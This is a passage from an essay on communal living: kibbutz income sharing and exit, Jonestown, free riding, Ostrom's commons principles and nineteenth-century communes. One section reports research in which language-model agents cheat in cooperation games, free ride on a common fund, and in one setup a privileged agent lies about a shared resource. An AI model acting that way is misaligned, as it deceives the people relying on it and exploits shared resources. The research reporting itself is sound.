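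The model leaves out laziness, the other standard objection to equal pay. Abramitzky argues that kibbutzim controlled it through social pressure, because members worked, ate and raised children alongside the same few hundred people. A veteran of Degania, the first kibbutz, recalled a man who had shirked. Nobody said anything to him, but the atmosphere at dinner made him leave the next morning. The method worked, but it required giving up more privacy than most Israelis evidently wanted to.

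### The kibbutz crisis

A financial crisis in the 1980s made it possible to test the model. Kibbutzim had borrowed heavily since the late 1970s, partly to enlarge members' homes so that children could live with their parents instead of in communal residences. High inflation kept shrinking the real value of these debts. After inflation reached 400% in 1984, the government linked loans to the price level from 1985 and kept interest rates high. The kibbutz movements found that they owed more than $5 billion (Abramitzky 2004, *Brain Drain and Adverse Selection*).

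Until then the kibbutzim had guaranteed one another's debts and kept their living standards similar. In 1989 the government, the banks and the kibbutzim set up a board that ended the mutual guarantee, and each kibbutz had to live on its own wealth. How much it had left depended a good deal on luck, such as when it had taken out its loans. This is useful to economists because communities that had been much alike suddenly differed widely in how much a leaver would lose.

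Abramitzky used census records to follow 3,768 people who lived on a kibbutz in 1983 and found that 986 of them (26%) had left by 1995, or about 2.5% a year. Among those of working age with complete records, 54% of leavers had at least a high school diploma, compared with 48% of stayers, and 13% of leavers had low-skilled jobs, compared with 23% of stayers. After allowing for other characteristics, Abramitzky found that finishing high school raised the chance of leaving by nearly ten percentage points.

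The leavers were also probably more capable than their qualifications suggested, though this result is less consistent. The 2007 paper reports that they earned more in the city than similar people who had always lived there. In the 2004 paper, this was true only of people in low-skilled occupations, while highly skilled leavers earned less than their city counterparts. The abstract of Abramitzky (2008), in *Testing Self-Selection in Migration*, also limits the finding about hidden skills to less educated leavers. Highly skilled leavers may have earned less because city employers placed little value on a manager's kibbutz experience, which would itself make leaving harder.

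Older studies found no drain of talent. In one, researchers tested a high school class on a kibbutz and traced its members seven years later. Those who had left were no more talented or educated than those who had stayed. These studies were small. They came out in 1982, when kibbutzim were still prosperous, so they may support the model, which predicts little drain as long as the common assets are large. Braude warns against generalising from the period 1983–1995 to the whole history of the kibbutz.

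Wealth also affected how much equality survived. From the late 1990s, many kibbutzim began to pay members partly according to their earnings. Abramitzky compared 184 kibbutzim that had settled on a pay system. He measured their wealth after the crisis using credit ratings, fixed capital and a government assessment. A kibbutz with average characteristics had about a 14% chance of keeping fully equal shares, while one that was a standard deviation richer had a 26% chance. When all kibbutzim still shared equally, the wealthier ones also lost fewer members.

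Abramitzky measured ideology by how many members voted for socialist parties, how far that vote had fallen, and whether a kibbutz belonged to the more socialist of the two main movements. Wealth alone accounted for 14% of the variation in equality, ideology alone for 6%, and the two together for 17%. Ideology had no clear relation to how many people left. This challenges a common view that shared belief held kibbutzim together.

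Belief still mattered. Membership of the more socialist movement raised the chance of full equality from about 14% to 23%, nearly as large an effect as that of wealth. Votes are also a rough measure of conviction, which makes its effect look smaller than it is. An abstract for another version of *The Limits of Equality* omits the comparison and reports only that ideology contributes to equality. Together, the measures of wealth and ideology left 83% of the variation unexplained.

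The evidence on wealth has problems too. Some kibbutzim came out of the crisis poor because they had expanded their factories recklessly, and bad management could have driven people away by itself. A kibbutz also becomes poorer when it loses its best engineers, so departures may have caused some of the poverty. The census records don't identify anyone's kibbutz, so Abramitzky could not check whether the poorest ones lost the most able people. Separate data support each half of the theory, but nobody has observed the two working together in the same communities.

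By 2003, 39 of the 268 kibbutzim still shared equally and only three had abandoned equality altogether. The most common arrangement was a "safety net", in which members keep much of what they earn and pay part of it into a common fund. Reform seems to have helped recruitment. Stanford Magazine reports that Kibbutz Negba went fifteen years without a new member, then nearly doubled its membership after similar changes. Braude points out that insurance proved more durable than equality. Braude also lists causes of the decline unrelated to income sharing, such as the loss of political support and better opportunities elsewhere.

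Kibbutzim with older members tended to choose less equality, although retired people do worse under performance pay. Abramitzky's explanation is that older members depended on younger members' work and accepted less equality to keep them from leaving. Leaving was harder for older members. Very few people moved out after the age of 45, by which time they had no house, no savings and few working years left in which to acquire them.

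### If AI did the work

The forfeited assets gave some members much more reason to stay than others. In the example with assets worth 30 a head, everyone receives 100. An able member could get the same outside and would lose nothing by leaving. A less able member would fall from 100 to 40. If the leaders were free to treat people differently, they could take almost 60 from the less able member before leaving became the better option, but nothing from the able member. The equal-sharing rule prevented this, because any cut had to apply to the able as well.

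Now suppose that AI does all the paid work, so nobody can earn anything outside, and that the community's automated farms and factories provide 70 a head. Abramitzky's model doesn't cover AI, but it is easy to extend to this case. θH and θL are both zero, so there is no gap between them, and even a poor community can share equally without losing its most able members.

Members lose their protection too. Anyone who leaves goes from 70 to nothing, so whoever controls the shared income could cut a critic's share to almost nothing without driving them out. Engineers would be as exposed as everyone else, and could no longer win better terms for the rest by threatening to leave.

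The result depends on whether people forfeit the income when they leave. Suppose 50 of the 70 came from a payment that people kept wherever they lived, such as a dividend from a national fund. Leaders could then threaten to withhold only the other 20.

| Situation | Income inside | Income after leaving | Effect of leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| People work; no common assets | 70 | 100 or 40 | The able gain 30; the others lose 30 |
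| People work; common assets yield 30 a head | 100 | 100 or 40 | The able lose nothing; the others lose 60 |
| AI works; leavers forfeit all income | 70 | 0 | Everyone loses 70 |
| AI works; 50 of the 70 is portable | 70 | 50 | Everyone loses 20 |

Traditional kibbutzim had a good economic reason to make leaving expensive. If members could have taken their income with them, the most able would have moved to the city with their high earnings and left the others with little, which would have ruined the kibbutz. Letting members take their income would be much safer after transformative AI, since everyone would leave with the same amount. Founders of a community whose members all have the same outside income should therefore have to give another reason for making it expensive to leave.

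A different kind of drain could still occur, because people differ in their needs as well as their earnings. If half the members cost 20 a year to look after and half cost 80, the members who cost less would be better off in a community of healthy people. The payment would therefore have to be larger for people with greater needs, so that no community gained by losing them.

Portable income also gives power to whoever pays it. A person can leave a community, but can't easily leave a national fund or a world federation. If the officials who run the fund or federation could suspend a person's payments, they would have the same hold over a whole population that a commune's treasurer has over a few hundred people. The payment protects people only if it is a legal right that no official can withdraw as a punishment.

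### Jonestown

The Peoples Temple shows what can happen when a leader makes it almost impossible to leave. Jim Jones founded it in Indianapolis in the 1950s and moved it to California in 1965. He preached racial equality and socialism, and the Temple helped poor and elderly people. Many members signed over their houses, wages and pension cheques.

In California, people could still leave. Eight young members left together in 1973, and others followed and later talked to journalists. In the summer of 1977, as a magazine prepared to publish their accounts, Jones moved most of his followers to a settlement the Temple had been clearing in the Guyanese rainforest.

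About a thousand people lived there by the following year. Temple staff kept residents' passports and money and censored their letters. Armed guards patrolled the settlement, and the nearest town was several miles away through the forest. Members informed on one another, even within families, and Jones punished people who said they wanted to go home. On what he called "white nights", he told residents that enemies were about to attack, and sometimes had them rehearse a mass suicide.

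Jonestown's residents were free to leave under Guyanese law. American consular officials visited several times and asked residents whether the Temple was holding them against their will, and the residents said no. They had no money, their relatives were still in the settlement, and they could not be sure that an official who left that afternoon could protect them. An inspector who relied on such interviews would have concluded that everyone was there by choice.

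Deborah Layton, a trusted member, escaped in May 1978 and warned the American authorities about the rehearsals. In November Congressman Leo Ryan came to investigate, with journalists and some of the residents' relatives. About fifteen people asked to leave with him. Another eleven escaped through the forest on the morning of 18 November, some of them pretending to go on a picnic. That afternoon Temple gunmen attacked Ryan's party at the local airstrip and killed him and four others. Jones then ordered his followers to take poison, with guards standing by. At the settlement 909 people died, about 300 of them children.

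A kibbutz could easily have absorbed the loss of fifteen people in a thousand, but it mattered to Jones because of what they would tell people outside. A leader who depends on secrecy has reason to stop every departure, even by members whose work is worth little, so the economic model misses the worst cases. A federation therefore can't protect the right to leave just by asking people whether they want to leave. Inspectors would have to take people and their families somewhere safe, with money and documents, and ask them there.

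### Children

Grace Stoen left the Peoples Temple in 1976 without her four-year-old son, John. Jones claimed to be the boy's father and took him to Guyana. A judge there ordered the Temple to bring John to court, but nobody enforced the order, and he died at Jonestown when he was six. His mother could leave only without him, and an income she could take with her would not have changed that.

Children also raise a problem, even if no parent wants to leave. Parents can't consent on their children's behalf, and by the time the children are old enough to choose, the community has shaped what they know, whom they love and what they can do. Abramitzky treats young people born on a kibbutz like the founders, because they too don't yet know their abilities. This works well for predicting who will leave, but unlike the founders, these young people never agreed to give up property and grew up in families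 with nothing to pass on.

Even so, kibbutz children were in a fairly good position to leave. The kibbutz paid for up to fourteen years of schooling, and nearly all the children went on to meet other Israelis during military service. Most people who left were between 20 and 40. Leaving is harder for children in more closed communities. Braude suggests that Israel's ultra-Orthodox society resembles the kibbutz in several ways, including strong pressure against leaving and little incentive to learn skills that employers want. A young man who has studied only religious texts may be legally free to leave but have no way to make a living.

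American courts have faced the same question. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the Supreme Court allowed parents from the Amish, a traditional Christian farming community, to take their children out of school after the eighth grade, at about fourteen. Justice William Douglas objected that the court had heard from only one of the three children, and that a child who wanted to become a pianist or an astronaut might need more schooling than the parents allowed.

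If AI did most paid work, a child's lack of job skills would matter less, but ignorance of other ways of life and having nobody outside to turn to would matter just as much. A portable income could be paid from birth into an account that neither parents nor leaders could spend. Every child could also learn a language used outside the community, have regular contact with an adult from elsewhere, and have the right to spend a year away before becoming a full member. Some communities would see these rules as an attack on their faith. They would be partly right, because a way of life that depends on children not knowing about any other could not continue under them.

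### Does free movement discipline communities?

Kibbutz members who wanted to leave had advantages that people in a meta-utopia might lack. They could earn a wage from their first month in the city. They read the same newspapers as other Israelis and knew what city life was like. They could also move to Tel Aviv without needing anyone there to admit them.

The kibbutzim's admissions committees tried to admit only people who could earn at least as much as the average member, because people with poor prospects have the most to gain from equal shares. Even so, Abramitzky found that those admitted had earned less before joining than similar people who stayed in the city. Any other egalitarian community would have the same reason to be selective. If communities owned all the habitable land and could turn people away, a person rejected by all the others would have nowhere to go, even with a right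 to leave.

Nozick's own argument points to the same weakness. In his thought experiment, worlds compete for inhabitants and will offer each person up to the value of what they add. This competition protects people whom others want but does much less for someone who is old, ill or difficult. Once AI can do most jobs better than people, such competition may give little economic protection to anyone, although people would still want one another as friends, partners and neighbours.

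Members' departures pushed the kibbutzim to change how they paid people, and few kibbutzim closed. But the pressure came from members with good options elsewhere, and the changes suited them. A software engineer could use the right to leave to get better terms, while a retired laundry worker with the same legal right could not.

Defenders of Nozick can reply that his federation of communities should be compared with a single state, not with an ideal world. Emigrating is much harder than leaving a kibbutz, and most states refuse most applicants, so a federation of many communities could be a great improvement even if leaving one remained hard. The political theorist Chandran Kukathas, who defends a similar archipelago of communities, argues that people can be free to leave even when they would lose a lot by leaving. He also thinks that a central authority strong enough to prevent those losses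 would be more dangerous than most of the communities it supervised. The feminist philosopher Susan Moller Okin answered that this freedom is worth least to those who need it most, such as girls whose community has given them little schooling and married them off early.

Defenders can also argue that not everybody has to move. In a market, a few careful shoppers keep prices down for careless ones, and a few mobile members might keep leaders honest for the rest. The history of the kibbutz partly supports this. As long as a kibbutz had to give everyone the same share, whatever it offered its engineers also went to its cooks. Once it could pay people differently, the engineers' threat to leave no longer helped the cooks. So the argument holds for communities that must treat their members alike. A federation could make equal treatment a condition of recognition, but that would remove some of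 the variety that meta-utopia is meant to allow.

Private help might make up for some of what members lack. Communities that want new people could pay their moving costs, charities could run shelters, and careful recruits could demand a written promise of what they would get back if they left. All of this is compatible with a very small central authority. Such help would do the most for people who are attractive to other communities or who think ahead, and the least for children and for people like the residents of Jonestown, whose incoming mail was censored.

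Guaranteed income and a refuge open to everyone would fill more of the gap, but somebody would have to pay for them, and Nozick thought that taxing people to help others violated their rights. His own theory of property may offer a way around this objection. He held that people may take unowned things only if nobody ends up worse off as a result, so the owner of the only waterhole in a desert may not charge whatever he likes for a drink. If communities had claimed all the land, a person expelled from one and refused by the rest would be in much the same position as someone who needs that water. A follower of Nozick could then accept that all communities have a duty to maintain at least one place that admits anyone, as compensation for having left no land free.

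## How members come to trust one another

Most communities can choose their members, and they want people who will do their share. These people are hard to identify in advance because every applicant promises to work, and those who don't intend to can make the promise just as easily.

### Free riding

Free riding means enjoying what a group produces without contributing to it. Suppose that an hour's work on a commune's farm produces food worth 1.6 hours of free time, and that the N members share the food equally. If everyone works an hour, each gives up one hour and gets back 1.6. But each member gets back only 1.6/N of an hour from their own hour of work, which is about 14 minutes in a group of seven and one minute in a group of a hundred. Each member therefore does best by not working while the others work, and if they all reason this way, the farm produces no food.

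Many people work out of pride, friendship or belief rather than calculation, and few communes would have survived a winter otherwise. But people feel these motives to different degrees, and a commune that promises everyone a living will attract some who feel them weakly. Members who suspect others of shirking may then do less themselves, so trust can collapse even if most members would gladly work as long as the rest did.

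### Sacrifice as a filter

Many long-lived religious groups make demands that look wasteful, such as odd clothes or a ban on coffee. Iannaccone (1992), in *Sacrifice and Stigma*, argued that such rules can leave rational members better off. He treated religion as a club good, which members produce together and enjoy more when the others take part wholeheartedly. A hymn, for example, sounds better when everybody sings. Leaders can't measure devotion, so they can't expel the half-hearted directly, but they can easily see who follows the rules on clothing and coffee.

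An invented example shows how the filter works. Suppose life outside is worth 50 to everyone. In a commune that accepts anyone, life is worth 70 to a devoted member and 60 to a half-hearted one, so both join. If only the devoted belonged, the singing and the harvest would improve, and life there would be worth 100 to each of them and 65 to a half-hearted person who slipped in. Now the commune adopts a rule that makes life there worth 20 less to every member. A half-hearted person would get only 45, so he stays away. The devoted get 80, which is 10 more than before, even though the rule's only direct effect is to make them uncomfortable.

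The sacrifice has to be the right size. With these numbers, a sacrifice of less than 15 doesn't keep the half-hearted out, and one of more than 30 leaves the devoted worse off than they were in the mixed commune. Founders can't see these values, so they have to guess.

Strict rules also lead members to spend more time with the group, because people who can't drink and who look strange in town have less reason to go there. Everyday Sociology Blog's *Strict vs. Lax Churches* (2008) quotes Iannaccone's remark that potential members must "participate fully or not at all". The blog adds that strictness makes leaving harder. Strict groups may last because their members are more trustworthy, or just because those members have nowhere else to go.

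Aimone, Iannaccone and colleagues tested in a laboratory whether sacrifice works without ideology or social pressure. Subjects divided money between a private account and a group fund. They could choose to join groups in which the private account paid a lower return, a sacrifice with no meaning attached. Free riders tended to avoid those groups, and the people who joined put more into the fund, since money they kept earned less. So sacrifice can screen out free riders without religion, at least in a short game for money.

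### The test on nineteenth-century communes

The historical evidence is less encouraging for secular groups. Sosis and Bressler checked the records of their 83 American communes for 22 kinds of burdensome requirement. Religious communes imposed an average of 7.0 of these and secular ones 3.0. Each additional requirement cut a religious commune's odds of dissolving in a given year by about 14%, but the number of requirements had no statistically significant effect among secular communes.

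A rough calculation suggests that requirements could account for part of the religious communes' advantage, but probably not all of it. The religious communes in Stephan and Stephan's study had a yearly risk of about 4.5%. If that is the risk with seven requirements, a religious commune with ten would have a risk of about 3%, and one with three, the secular average, would have a risk of about 8%, half the 16% that secular communes faced.

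Sosis and Bressler attribute the difference to sanctity, a concept from the anthropologist Roy Rappaport. A secular commune that bans meat must give a reason, such as health or thrift, which members can check and dispute. A religious commune can say that God forbids meat, which no experience can disprove, so its members can accept the ban without repeatedly arguing about it. This might also reconcile the historical result with the laboratory one. The experimenter fixed the rules of the game, whereas members of a secular commune could vote to drop any rule they came to dislike.

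The explanation is plausible, but the study did not measure sanctity. People can also stop believing a claim that nobody can disprove, as John Humphrey Noyes found at Oneida. Secular communes imposed so few requirements that any effect would have been hard to detect.

The result for religious communes has weaknesses too. Simply counting requirements gives a ban on coffee the same weight as lifelong celibacy. Communes that lasted longer had more time to adopt rules and more visitors to write them down, so some of the recorded requirements may be a result of their survival. Strict communes may also have attracted people who were already devoted.

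The number of requirements a commune imposed did not predict whether disputes or economic failure ended it. If sacrifice made communes last by creating trust, we would expect strict communes to break up over quarrels less often than lenient ones, though the records may be too poor to show this. The evidence that strict religious communes lasted longer is much stronger than the evidence that trust was the reason. It does not support making members' lives harder in a secular project such as Praxis in the hope that they will trust one another more.

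### Trust without sacrifice

A community can also admit people gradually. Twin Oaks, a secular commune of about a hundred people in Virginia, asks applicants to visit for three weeks and then live there for six months as provisional members. The trial tests the qualities the commune cares about, such as whether someone washes up and gets along with the others. But people can behave well for six months if they know when the trial ends. The method also depends on members who have worked beside the newcomer. A commune of a hundred can get to know ten newcomers a year, but a city of 10 million that grew by 5% a year would have half a million to assess, and hardly anyone would know more than a few of them.

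Members of a small group keep watching one another after the trial is over. Adam Smith observed in 1776 that a poor man behaves well in his village because his neighbours notice what he does. In a large city nobody notices, and he may fall into vice unless he joins a small religious sect, whose members will watch him. The Berkley Center's *part 2a small religious sects are weird* points out that Smith also found the morals of such sects "disagreeably rigorous and unsocial". Being watched keeps members from shirking, but it can also make life unpleasant for those who are merely different.

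Members quickly lose the ability to watch one another as their group grows. A commune of 18, the average in the 1995 directory, contains 153 pairs of people who need to know each other. A village of 150 contains about 11,000 pairs, and a town of 5,000 about 12.5 million. Gossip helps up to a certain size, because people can rely on what a friend says about a stranger, but in a town most strangers have no friend in common.

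Larger groups need more formal rules. Elinor Ostrom's 1990 book *Governing the Commons* examined fisheries, pastures and irrigation systems that their users had managed themselves, in some cases for centuries. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 forbade anyone to send more cows to the common summer pasture than they could feed through the winter. The official who enforced it kept half of the fines. Ostrom found eight principles behind the systems that lasted:

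1. Everyone knows who may use the resource and where it ends.
2. The rules suit local conditions, and people who get more out of the resource also put more in.
3. Most people who live under the rules can take part in changing them.
4. The monitors are users themselves or answer to the users.
5. Penalties start small and rise for serious or repeated offences.
6. Members can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.
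7. The government lets users make their own rules.
8. In large systems, small groups deal with local matters and wider bodies deal with the rest.

Monitoring and graduated penalties are the most direct way to deal with free riding. Most people will keep a rule if they trust others to keep it too, and they gain that trust by seeing that somebody checks. A small first fine lets offenders know that someone noticed, without driving away a family that has had a bad year. Iannaccone's filter requires sacrifices from every member in advance, while Ostrom's system mainly penalizes those who break the rules. Ostrom's system therefore burdens honest members much less, provided that the monitors can see what people do.

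The systems in Ostrom's book served between about 50 and 15,000 people. The eighth principle allows larger systems, because each local group can watch its own members. But the people who used these systems generally expected their children to depend on the same meadow or canal, which gave them a strong reason to look after it. They could also see for themselves when the grass was short. In a city where people move house every few years, the monitors are paid strangers, and somebody else has to check that they do their job.

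### What AI could check and what it could fake

AI might make it easy to see who does their share, even among millions of people. A system could record who turned up for a kitchen shift, test whether a repair works and compare the treasurer's report with the bank's records. It could also hold two members' deposits and release the money once both had kept their side of a bargain. In Iannaccone's model, groups demand odd clothes only because they can't observe effort. Better observation would remove that reason, though this is an inference from the model rather than a finding about real communities.

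Some contributions would remain hard to see. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* warns that rewarding easily measured activities can distort how people perform, at the expense of less visible work. A commune needs members to work in the kitchen and to be patient with difficult neighbours, but a machine can measure hours in the kitchen much more easily than patience.

AI also makes it easier to fake commitment. A signal of commitment is useful only if it is harder for a half-hearted person to give than for a devoted one. A thoughtful application, a year of contributions to online discussions and a set of warm references all used to take time, which half-hearted people were less willing to spend. AI can now produce them with almost no effort. Network states are especially vulnerable to this because they recruit online. Even if each of Praxis's 4,500 would-be settlers had written an essay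 about moving, they would still be weak evidence of demand.

Some signals of commitment are much harder to fake because software can't perform them for an applicant. Applicants still have to move house, risk their own savings or dig a ditch beside the people they hope to live with. A community that wants to know who is serious may therefore have to bring people together in person much earlier than its founders would like.

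Easy monitoring is also dangerous because it can be one-sided. Villagers can watch the neighbours who see them skip work, but an AI monitor reports to whoever runs it. The leaders of Rajneeshpuram bugged their own commune, but they were limited by the time it took people to listen to the recordings. AI could follow every conversation at once, so a leader could learn of a complaint before the members who shared it had found one another.

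Total surveillance would also remove much of the evidence people use to decide whom to trust. If nobody can break a rule unnoticed, keeping the rule reveals little about a person's character. Members would rely on the system and its operator, and would know little about how their neighbours would behave if it failed.

Making monitors answer to the people they watch, which is Ostrom's fourth principle, could limit the danger. Members could vote on which facts a monitoring system may check. The system could report only whether someone did a shift and then delete the recording. Leaders should face the same checks, and every member should be able to see the results.

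### Experiments with groups of AI agents

Some researchers have begun to test such arrangements on groups of language models. In one informal simulation, five characters based on members of Brook Farm, a Massachusetts commune of the 1840s, ran out of food because hardly anyone would farm. This result is very weak evidence because the designer reported only one run and the model probably knew the real history.

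The more careful experiments use simple games. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had six models play four games in which everyone gains if all cooperate but each player gains more by cheating. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, a player who cooperates loses one point and gives the other player two. They told each model to maximise its own points, then compared several arrangements that might make cooperation worthwhile. They also simulated a population in which users switch to whichever models score best.

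| Arrangement | How it works | Share of the possible gain | After users switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Players meet once | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation, detailed | New partners each round; players see a partner's record and the records of that partner's earlier partners | 23% | Not measured |
| Reputation, simple | New partners each round; players see only a partner's own record | 32% | Not measured |
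| Repetition | The same players meet again and again | 59% | 99% |
| Mediator | Players may let a third party with a published plan decide for them | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | Players agree on payments that depend on what each of them does | 80% | 100% |

Repeated play with one partner resembles life in a small commune, while relying on reputation resembles life among strangers in a city. In theory either can sustain full cooperation, but the models did much worse with reputation. They even cooperated less with a partner who had cooperated in the previous round than with one who had no record. People may handle reputation better, since an earlier experiment suggested that they give more when relying on it than in repeated play with one partner.

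Contracts and mediators did best, but the game enforced them perfectly and at no cost. In a real community, someone would have to verify what people did and collect the payments. The experiment therefore suggests how valuable reliable enforcement would be, but it doesn't test whether AI could provide it.

*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that larger groups did much worse than small ones. It simulated 512 users whose AI assistants had either selfish or public-spirited instructions. Users could copy others who earned more, but the assistants were anonymous and could not talk to one another. On a scale from the worst possible result (0%) to the best (100%), groups of four scored 65%, 57% and 91% in three games, while groups of 64 scored 4%, 23% and 15%.

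Small groups probably sustain cooperation better because some consist entirely of cooperators by chance, and these do so well that others copy them. If half the population cooperates, about one in 16 groups of four will be all cooperators. For groups of 64, the chance is less than one in a billion billion. The result fits the idea that a federation of small communities could sustain cooperation more easily than one large community. But real people can talk and choose their company, so large groups are less hopeless than this result suggests.

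Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) partly tested Ostrom's penalties in *Corrupted by Reasoning*. In each of 15 rounds, seven agents chose between a group with sanctions and one without. Every agent received 20 tokens and could put some into a common fund, which was multiplied by 1.6 and shared out. In the group with sanctions, an agent could also spend one token to take three from another agent or to give it one. In an earlier human experiment with the same design, people contributed 18.3 tokens on average and used punishment more than reward.

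The conventional language models contributed between 14 and 19 tokens, and they rewarded one another far more often than they punished. Some models trained to reason at length did badly. One of them, o1-mini, contributed 5.4 tokens on average, and 69% of its choices counted as free riding. This difference between the two kinds of model may be out of date, because Tewolde and colleagues found that newer models of both kinds nearly always cheat when no arrangement discourages it.

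Leadership can help as well. In *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) gave groups of agents a shared stock of fish and let them elect a leader, who could persuade the others but not command them. Groups with elected leaders earned 55% more and lasted more than twice as long as groups with no leader. In one set of runs, groups with elected leaders survived an average of 4.5 out of six rounds, compared with 1.9 for groups without one.

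A permanent leader instructed to care about the group did better still, at 5.8 rounds, while one instructed to be ruthlessly selfish lasted only 1.1. Elections were therefore worse than a guaranteed good leader but much better than a bad one. The researchers could guarantee a good leader because they wrote the leader's character themselves, which no real community can do with its founder.

Real power over the resource made groups much less likely to survive. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026), four agents drew on a common pool that doubled after each round, up to a limit. When all four had equal power, five of the six models in the main results sustained the pool for all 12 rounds in every run. Borah then made one agent a "boss", who chose last after seeing what the others had taken. The boss could take no more than a worker could, yet the share of groups that survived fell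 by 53% on average. It fell by 77% with a "king" who could take everything that was left, and by 87% with a king who could also lie about the size of the pool.

Borah ran each version only five times per model, so the exact percentages are uncertain. But the boss's result is relevant to surveillance, because the boss's only advantage besides the title was seeing what everyone else had done before acting. An operator who could watch all the members of a community without being seen would have a similar advantage.

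Researchers wrote the rules for the agents in these games. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) let agents write their own. Five agents shared a fishery, proposed laws as short computer programs and voted on them, and the software enforced the laws that passed. When there were plenty of fish, the share of groups that got through all 12 rounds without anyone starving rose from 52.5% to 75%. This improvement was not statistically significant after Rehm corrected for the number of comparisons, so it could be due to chance. When there were too few fish for five, self-government hardly helped, and only 2.5% of groups finished without a starvation.

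The agents often saw that expelling some members would save the group, and they drafted laws to do so, but then voted those laws down. To find out why, Rehm showed many agents the same law and changed only the details. The law received 8% of votes when the ballot named a member who would have to leave at once, and 55% when the ballot named nobody and the expulsion would happen later. Most voters in the second case mentioned the expulsion when they explained their vote, so they had not simply overlooked it.

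If people behave similarly, a community should agree on its penalties before anyone has broken a rule, because it is much harder to punish a neighbour whose name is on the ballot. But whoever designs the ballot could use the same effect to get a cruel law passed. A fair procedure may protect against this. When Rehm told voters that an expulsion required evidence and a prior warning, neither of which the law provided, support for expelling another agent fell by 28 percentage points. Telling them that the agent would die reduced support by only 10 points.

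Rehm also tried giving the group a reserve of 100 units in a common treasury, which the agents could share out only by passing a law. In 10 of 40 runs, all five agents then survived to the end, and proposals to expel anyone almost disappeared.

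## Whether abundance would have saved them

Rehm's agents almost stopped trying to expel one another once they had a reserve to share, but food was the only thing they could quarrel about. Many plans for life after transformative AI, including viatopia and meta-utopia, rely on abundance, which may not calm human communities as much. Poverty certainly helped to end many communes, but a few that started rich or became rich still had serious quarrels.

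### New Harmony, 1825–1827

Robert Owen spared his followers the usual hard first years by buying them a finished town from George Rapp's Harmonists, who were moving back to Pennsylvania. Few communes have started with so much. Real Utopia quotes the historian Bauke Ritsert Rinsma, who puts the price at $175,000 for the village, its factories, 27,500 acres, livestock and enough food to last a thousand people a year. Owen then spent another $15,000 on supplies. EBSCO gives a much lower price, $95,000 for 20,000 acres and 180 buildings, which may leave out the equipment and provisions.

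The community took almost anyone, though it accepted black people only as "helpers". About 800 people arrived within three weeks, before Owen could choose among them. *The New Harmony Communities* (Lockwood, 1902) describes a mixture of progressive thinkers, cranks and people who hoped to live without working. That October the town's newspaper counted only 36 farmers and field labourers, alongside 17 shoemakers and eight hatters. The large dye house stood idle because nobody knew how to run it, and the pottery had no workers.

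The first constitution let Owen appoint the governing committee, on the grounds that he had paid for everything and bore the risk. He left for Britain after little more than a month and stayed away until January 1826. While he was away, one member, Thomas Pears, complained to his uncle that "we are living in an aristocracy". When Owen came back, he was so pleased with the town that he ended the trial period two years early. On 5 February the members adopted a second constitution, which provided for equal treatment and for a trust to hold the land for ever. Two weeks later the new executive committee asked Owen to take charge for a year because the system wasn't working.

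Equal pay made it harder for New Harmony to recruit skilled tradespeople, according to *Chapter 3* (2007), a history of the community. Groups began to break away and settle elsewhere on Owen's land. About 120 people who disliked his views on religion founded Macluria, where women could not vote. Another 60 or 70 founded Feiba Peveli, whose name encoded its latitude and longitude. The remaining members divided themselves into three societies by occupation, and the various groups argued over boundaries and crops. In February 1827 the assembly expelled many members, and in March two of Owen's sons announced in the newspaper that New Harmony was no longer a community.

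The worst dispute over money came the following month. Rapp's adopted son arrived to collect the last $40,000 of the purchase price, half of it a year early. Owen claimed $90,000 from William Maclure, a wealthy geologist whom he considered his partner. Maclure denied that he owed it, paid the Harmonists himself in exchange for Owen's bonds, and sued Owen for the money. Owen sued him back, and they settled through arbitration. This fight can't have ended the experiment, because Owen's sons had already declared it over. Owen lost about $200,000 on New Harmony, most of his fortune, but the community failed before he ran out of money.

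American Heritage's *Utopia, Limited* (2025) points out that the same town had housed two very different experiments. The Harmonists had prospered there for a decade with the same fields and mills. They shared a faith and had worked together for years, whereas most of Owen's members had only just met. AI could have made up for part of this difference by running the dye house, and nobody would have minded people who came to avoid work if machines had done the work. But the farmers who left for Macluria would still have objected to Owen's views on religion.

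### Brook Farm, 1841–1847

Brook Farm was short of money from the beginning. George Ripley, a former Unitarian minister, and his wife Sophia founded it on a farm outside Boston. Inspired by transcendentalism, a New England movement that trusted individual conscience over church doctrine, they wanted to combine farm work with study. They borrowed nearly all of the roughly $10,500 that the land cost. The soil was poor and few members had farmed before, so the community depended on fees from its school, which prepared pupils for college.

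In 1844 the members adopted the system of Charles Fourier, which divided work among specialised groups, and they recruited carpenters, shoemakers and other craftsmen. Membership peaked at roughly 120. They also started building a phalanstery, a large residence for many families. But the school lost pupils after the change, and a smallpox outbreak in 1845 made matters worse. On 3 March 1846 the unfinished phalanstery, which had cost about $7,000 and was uninsured, burned down. The community closed the next year, owing around $17,000, and Ripley did not finish paying its debts until 1862.

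Brook Farm is the best example here of a commune that money might have saved. Many former members remembered it fondly, and an insurance payment would have let them rebuild. But the history of another Fourierist community gives reason to doubt it. After the North American Phalanx in New Jersey lost its mills in a fire in 1854, the newspaper editor Horace Greeley offered to lend it $12,000 for new ones. While the members were discussing where to build, somebody suggested disbanding instead, and a majority agreed. The Wisconsin Phalanx, which had about 180 members at its peak, disbanded in 1850 even though its property was worth more than its debts. A fire or a debt may simply prompt a closure that members already wanted.

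### Communities that grew rich

After selling New Harmony, the Harmonists built a third town, Economy, near Pittsburgh, and became rich from manufacturing. In 1831 they welcomed Bernhard Müller, a German mystic who called himself Count de Leon and claimed to have the philosopher's stone. Müller opposed the society's rule of celibacy and challenged Rapp's leadership. About 250 of the roughly 750 members left with him in 1832, and the society paid them $105,000, or about $420 each, to give up their claims. The society's wealth had not prevented the quarrel, but it allowed the two sides to part without dividing the town.

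Later in the century, the Harmonists came closer than any other commune in this account to living without work. They had invested in railways, coal and oil, and they hired labourers to do many of the jobs in Economy. When the journalist Charles Nordhoff visited in the 1870s, he found about 110 members, most of them elderly, and heard that the society was worth two to three million dollars, or roughly $20,000 a head. Daily life was peaceful. But each death left the fortune to fewer people, and outsiders began to take an interest in it. Descendants of former members sued for a share and lost in the Supreme Court in 1902. The last few members dissolved the society in 1905.

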